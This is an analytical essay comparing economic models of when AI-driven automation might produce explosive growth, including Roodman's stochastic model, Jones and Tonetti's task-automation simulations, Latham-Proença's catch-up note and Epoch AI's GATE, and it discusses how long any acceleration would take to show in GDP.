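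Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It was ahead only because it had grown faster than von Foerster's curve in earlier years. By 1994 the growth rate was no longer rising as the prediction assumed. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Following the curve required growth of more than 2.1% from about 1980 and 3% by 1994 (own arithmetic). For the start of 2026, the curve gives about 205 billion people, but the world had a little over eight billion.

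The 5.5-year standard error measured how closely the data fitted the chosen curve, assuming that the curve was right and would stay right. It did not include the risk that the curve would stop holding. Families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and fitting the earlier data more carefully would not have shown how much that would matter. The same objection applies to any narrow range around a singularity date.

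The feedback between population and ideas that Michael Kremer studied in 1993 is an economic explanation for the pattern. According to Roodman, Kremer used population estimates going back a million years. His theory explains the past acceleration without implying that it must continue, and his work doesn't forecast a particular date. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that such theories, together with the fall in birth rates, can explain both ten thousand years of accelerating world output and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years. AI workers could restore the lost link from output to labour, and a laboratory can copy an AI system in minutes, while a child takes two decades to become a researcher. But we can't infer from the historical curve when the link would return or how strong it would be.

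In 2000, Robin Hanson fitted a different kind of curve to world output instead of population. He described history as a series of exponential phases (hunting, farming and industry), each growing much faster than the last. He extended the series and suggested, with little confidence, that another phase might begin within the following century, with an economy that doubles in days. That period has not ended, and the forecast depends on only two past transitions. It has no singularity date because growth within each phase is steady. Hanson's curve and a hyperbola can both fit the same long record reasonably well but imply very different futures.

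Roodman's own model represents world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 as a process that tends to accelerate but is subject to random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects persist. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, one path explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance that growth never explodes is less than one in 10^68.

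A probability that small is a reason to doubt the model. Its predicted ranges account for random shocks and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and Roodman's own tests suggest that it is. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to some date and compared the next observation with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, and all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, these observations would be spread evenly across the predicted percentiles. The Industrial Revolution was more sudden than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower.

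The data are also less independent of the earlier population studies than they appear. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of world output before then are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. The first value in the series, for example, is four million people multiplied by $400 each.

Roodman also draws a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, but this date is sensitive to recent growth. On this curve, which has an ε of about 0.56, world output grows 6.4% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7% a year. If we keep the same ε but start from that slower growth in 2019, the formula gives 2068 (own arithmetic), which is outside Roodman's 95% range.

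## When would the change show up in GDP?

A growth takeoff could begin long before economists could see it in GDP, because growth varies from year to year for many other reasons. Suppose growth averages 2% a year and typically varies by two percentage points around that average. Economists would need about four years of data to be fairly sure that the average had risen to 4%, 16 years for a rise to 3%, and 64 years for a rise to 2.5% (own arithmetic, for a difference of two standard errors).

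Forecasts of how much growth will rise also differ widely. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in rich countries within the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation. They contrast this with forecasts from people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mentioned 10% to 15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% or more. After 15 years, an economy would be about twice as large if it grew 4.5% a year, six times as large at 12.5%, and 51 times as large at 30% (own arithmetic).

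### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how automation has worked since 1950. They divide productivity growth in American private business into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Productivity growth is the sum of a baseline and the extra growth from having machines do some of the work. The baseline is how much better workers get at a given task each year, plus gains not tied to particular tasks, such as better products. From 1950 to 2023, the baseline was about −0.1% a year and the extra growth from machines was 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.3%, which together give productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

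Official statistics don't show how fast people or machines improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer these rates. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year, and machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With θ = 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks raises labour productivity by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. That explains all the growth, so people can't have become much better at their tasks, and most of the progress must have come from machines.

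The gap between machines and people is at least three percentage points a year in every industry studied, from farming to retail, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. These estimates depend heavily on the automation rate, which comes from ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The calculation also assumes that businesses tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs.

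It is hard to say how much of past growth came from automation. A business replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Suppose a task accounts for 1% of a company's costs when a machine takes it over. If machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, the company saves only about 0.3% of its total costs after ten years. At 9.5 points, it saves about 0.6% (own arithmetic).

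Automation's contribution is therefore zero if it includes only the moment a machine takes over a task, and 87% if it includes all later improvements on tasks automated after 1950. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts it at around half. Whichever definition is used, even if AI took over many tasks this year, much of the benefit to GDP would come later.

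### A slow acceleration and a fast one

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. In their model, θ is 0.3, β is 3, and the economy always invests 20% of its output.

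In one simulated future, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing.

| | Pace of private business | Pace of computer manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
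| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | about 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the slow version, GDP over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and returns to a slow rate in the second, but this century's GDP wouldn't show which was coming. In the fast version, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

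Both simulations start in 2020. In the fast one, growth starts at 4.2% and passes 5% by about 2026. The American economy has actually kept growing at roughly 2%, so the fast path's dates are already wrong. If machines everywhere instead began in 2026 to improve as fast as computers do, growth would reach almost 10% around 2046 and income would become infinite around 2066 (own arithmetic).

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, and it is 2.06 in the fast version. The formula for the time to infinity is t* = 1/(εg), where ε is Φ − 1 and g is the initial growth rate. With initial growth of 4.2% a year, the formula gives about 23 years. The full simulation takes 40 years because the tasks that people still do slow growth.

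In the slow version, Φ is 0.95. If the population grows 1% a year, the economy would eventually settle at 19% growth, but so slowly that growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. The 19% figure deserves little weight, because a Φ of 0.90 would lower it to 9% (own arithmetic). The path over the next 50 years is much less sensitive to Φ.

Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and some already have. The figures above are from March 2026. In January, the pair had put output 4% above what steady growth would give by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060, with machines improving at least five points a year faster than people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, reports 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, up from almost 10% in March. Individual figures changed a lot between January and July, but the changes are small compared with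 the gap between the two futures. Jones and Tonetti's paper has since appeared as an NBER working paper, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), dated 23 November.

The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to consider. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Jones doesn't rule out large gains, but he argues that they will be delayed because growth can't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold back output. According to the Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), growth could exceed 5% a year once machines do nearly all such tasks. The translation also discloses that Jones took leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which had approached him after he finished the article.

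### Rich countries first

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, models a much faster path. In it, machines take over all remaining human tasks in rich countries within 15 years. Automation starts slowly, speeds up and then slows, and growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. The table follows the note's formulas (own calculations).

| Years since the start | Human tasks taken over | Growth in rich countries |
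|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 24% | 4.4% |
| 7.5 | 50% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 12.2% |
| 15 | 100% | 18% |

Growth doubles after about four and a half years, so a few more years of GDP data would confirm the change. If machines could take over only half of the remaining tasks, growth would level off at 7.7%.

Latham-Proença's figures are not predictions in the same sense as those of Jones and Tonetti. He chose the 15 years by judgement, allowing a few years for AI research and software and roughly a decade more for factories, power supply, regulation and reorganisation. He considers anything from 5 to 30 years. With 30 years, the growth rate would take about nine years to double (own arithmetic). The note gives no calendar date for the start, and it takes growth at each stage from a curve drawn between 2% and 18%, not from a simulation of research or investment.

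The 18% comes from Korinek and Suh's scenarios of full automation. In an economy where machines do everything and technology stays the same,

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of machines − wear

In their scenario, each year a machine produces half its value, 10% of machines wear out, and people invest 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18%. If people invested 40%, growth would be 10%. At the 20% that Jones and Tonetti assume, it would be zero, because investment would only replace the machines that wear out (own arithmetic). Full automation therefore produces double-digit growth only if people also invest far more of their income than they do now, or if technology keeps improving.

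Latham-Proença focuses on how much later the change would reach poorer countries. A company automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. This happens later in poorer countries because workers cost less for the same output and machines cost more to finance, power and repair. If the cost of machines halves every three years and their cost relative to labour is ten times as high in a poorer country, the delay is about ten years.

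World GDP would then respond more slowly than GDP in rich countries. In year 10, rich countries would be growing 12.2% a year, while poorer ones would still be growing at their usual 2.5%. If each group produced half of the world's output at that point, world growth would be about 7% (own arithmetic). By year 25, the delay would leave poorer countries with about a fifth of the income they would have had if they had automated at the same time as rich countries.

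The ten-year figure is based partly on historical data. New technologies have recently reached poorer countries six to eight years after reaching the leading countries, and companies in poorer countries use them less intensively. But using a constant delay assumes that both groups of countries have the same mix of tasks. Poorer countries do more physical work, so they may wait longer if robots improve more slowly than software.

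### Letting the model choose investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates how much an economy would invest in AI, instead of fixing the share in advance. The investment pays for chips, chip factories and data centres, and for research on better chips and software. These determine effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Increasing the effective compute used for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and increasing the amount used to run AI provides more AI workers for each task. AI and people use other capital to produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

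Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind in 2023, in which computing power also drove automation. Epoch AI describes the combination in *GATE* as new because it also models investment decisions and the cost of expanding the capital stock quickly.

In the model, a hypothetical planner chooses the investment path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. In the basic version, this planner knows exactly what each investment will achieve. If full automation is ten years away, it is worth giving up consumption now to build the chips that will bring it closer, so investment can surge well before AI has raised GDP. Real investors would probably invest less, because they don't know what AI will be able to do and much of the benefit of their research goes to other companies. Users can add either complication to the model, and both tend to reduce investment.

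Another important setting is how much effective compute AI needs before it can do every task. At the growth rates used earlier, 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for software efficiency, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by about 11 months. If only software improved, the delay would be a little over two years (own arithmetic). If full automation needs ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, it would arrive in about nine years in the first case and 21 in the second.

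Growth also depends on what happens to workers whose tasks AI takes over. Users can assume either that they all move to the remaining human tasks or that they all leave the labour force for good, though the truth is probably in between. As in the farm example, moving workers raises the limit on output when tasks are hard to replace, so growth is faster under the first assumption while some tasks still need people.

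*GATE* is more useful for comparing such assumptions than for producing a single date. It leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, so its growth rates can't be compared directly with the 2% that has been typical in rich countries. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks that can all be automated with enough effective compute, although some might also need data that nobody has collected.

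### What could show up before GDP?

If faster growth takes years to confirm, other statistics might change first. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus published several tests of whether the economy was approaching a singularity and concluded that a singularity was not near. His central question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheaper computing should lead companies to buy so much more computing that its share of total income rises.

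Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. This suggests that θ is below one, as does most other evidence. But the data come from a December 2024 release, before AI took over much of the work described in the previous sections. The share could rise again if AI takes over new tasks faster than computing gets cheaper.

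A boom in software would also be hard to see in GDP at first. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if software became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Because software is only about 2% of GDP, output would rise by about 2% at θ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at θ = 0.3. The table repeats the calculation for all work that people could do on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. The last column, which is our own arithmetic, spreads the gain over ten years.

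| θ | Total rise in output | Extra growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.1 points |
| 0.75 | 238% | 12.9 points |

These figures leave out any effect on later research, and that effect could turn a software boom into a wider acceleration. They are a reasonable guide only to the first few years.

Past technologies also took decades to affect productivity. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until 1920. Steam raised annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points for 20 years, then by 0.38 points for another 20. With the year-to-year variation assumed earlier, detecting even the larger gain would take more than a century of data (own arithmetic).

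AI could spread faster than electricity did because companies can start using new software without rebuilding their factories. This argument is strong for office work but weak for construction or manufacturing. Moll and Imas think the predicted explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet they expect long delays before it shows up in GDP. Rapid progress in AI would therefore not by itself refute a forecast of 4% to 5% growth.

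### Why do the dates differ by decades?

The table compares the paths. Growth of 4%, twice the usual rate, serves as the sign of a visible acceleration.

| Model | θ | Speed of automation | Investment | When growth reaches 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, pace of private business | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 20% of output | after 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, pace of computers | 0.3 | about 4% a year at first | 20% of output | at once (2020 in the simulation) |
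| *GATE* | adjustable | depends on effective compute | chosen by a planner | depends on the settings |
| Latham-Proença | 1 | all human tasks within 15 years | not modelled separately | 4.6 years after automation takes off |

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth, which in the terms used here means a low θ. But Jones and Tonetti use the same low θ in both of their futures, and growth is 2.5% in 2075 in one and almost 10% in 2040 in the other. Growth is higher in the second because machines improve faster and therefore take over new tasks faster.

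The models differ widely on that speed. At the initial rates, automating half of the remaining human tasks would take 41 years in the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model, 17 years in the fast version, and seven and a half years in Latham-Proença's model (own arithmetic).

Raising θ in the slow version has a smaller effect than speeding up automation. At θ = 0.5, with the same rate of automation, Φ would be about 1.3 instead of just under one, so growth would eventually explode, but the formula for the time to infinity gives a wait of about 170 years. With θ kept at 0.3 and automation at the pace of computers, the wait would be the 23 years given earlier (own arithmetic).

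The two assumptions also interact. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, every task has equal weight, and people stay in their current jobs. The table shows how much this adds to annual growth, depending on how long the automation takes (own arithmetic from a formula by Jones and Tonetti).

| θ | Within 15 years | Within 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 4.1% |
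| 0.7 | 59% | 9.8% |

Even at θ = 0.3, automating nearly everything within 15 years would bring growth close to 10% a year, so a forecast of slow growth requires slow automation as well as a low θ. Over the range in the table, θ matters about as much as whether automation takes 15 or 75 years. But the higher values of θ come from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which probably overstate θ for individual tasks.

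The speed of automation therefore explains most of the spread between these dates, and θ explains the next largest share. Investment affects how high growth eventually goes more than when it first becomes visible. Speed is also the assumption with the weakest evidence. Jones and Tonetti take the historical rate from ChatGPT, and Latham-Proença says he holds his 15-year figure loosely.
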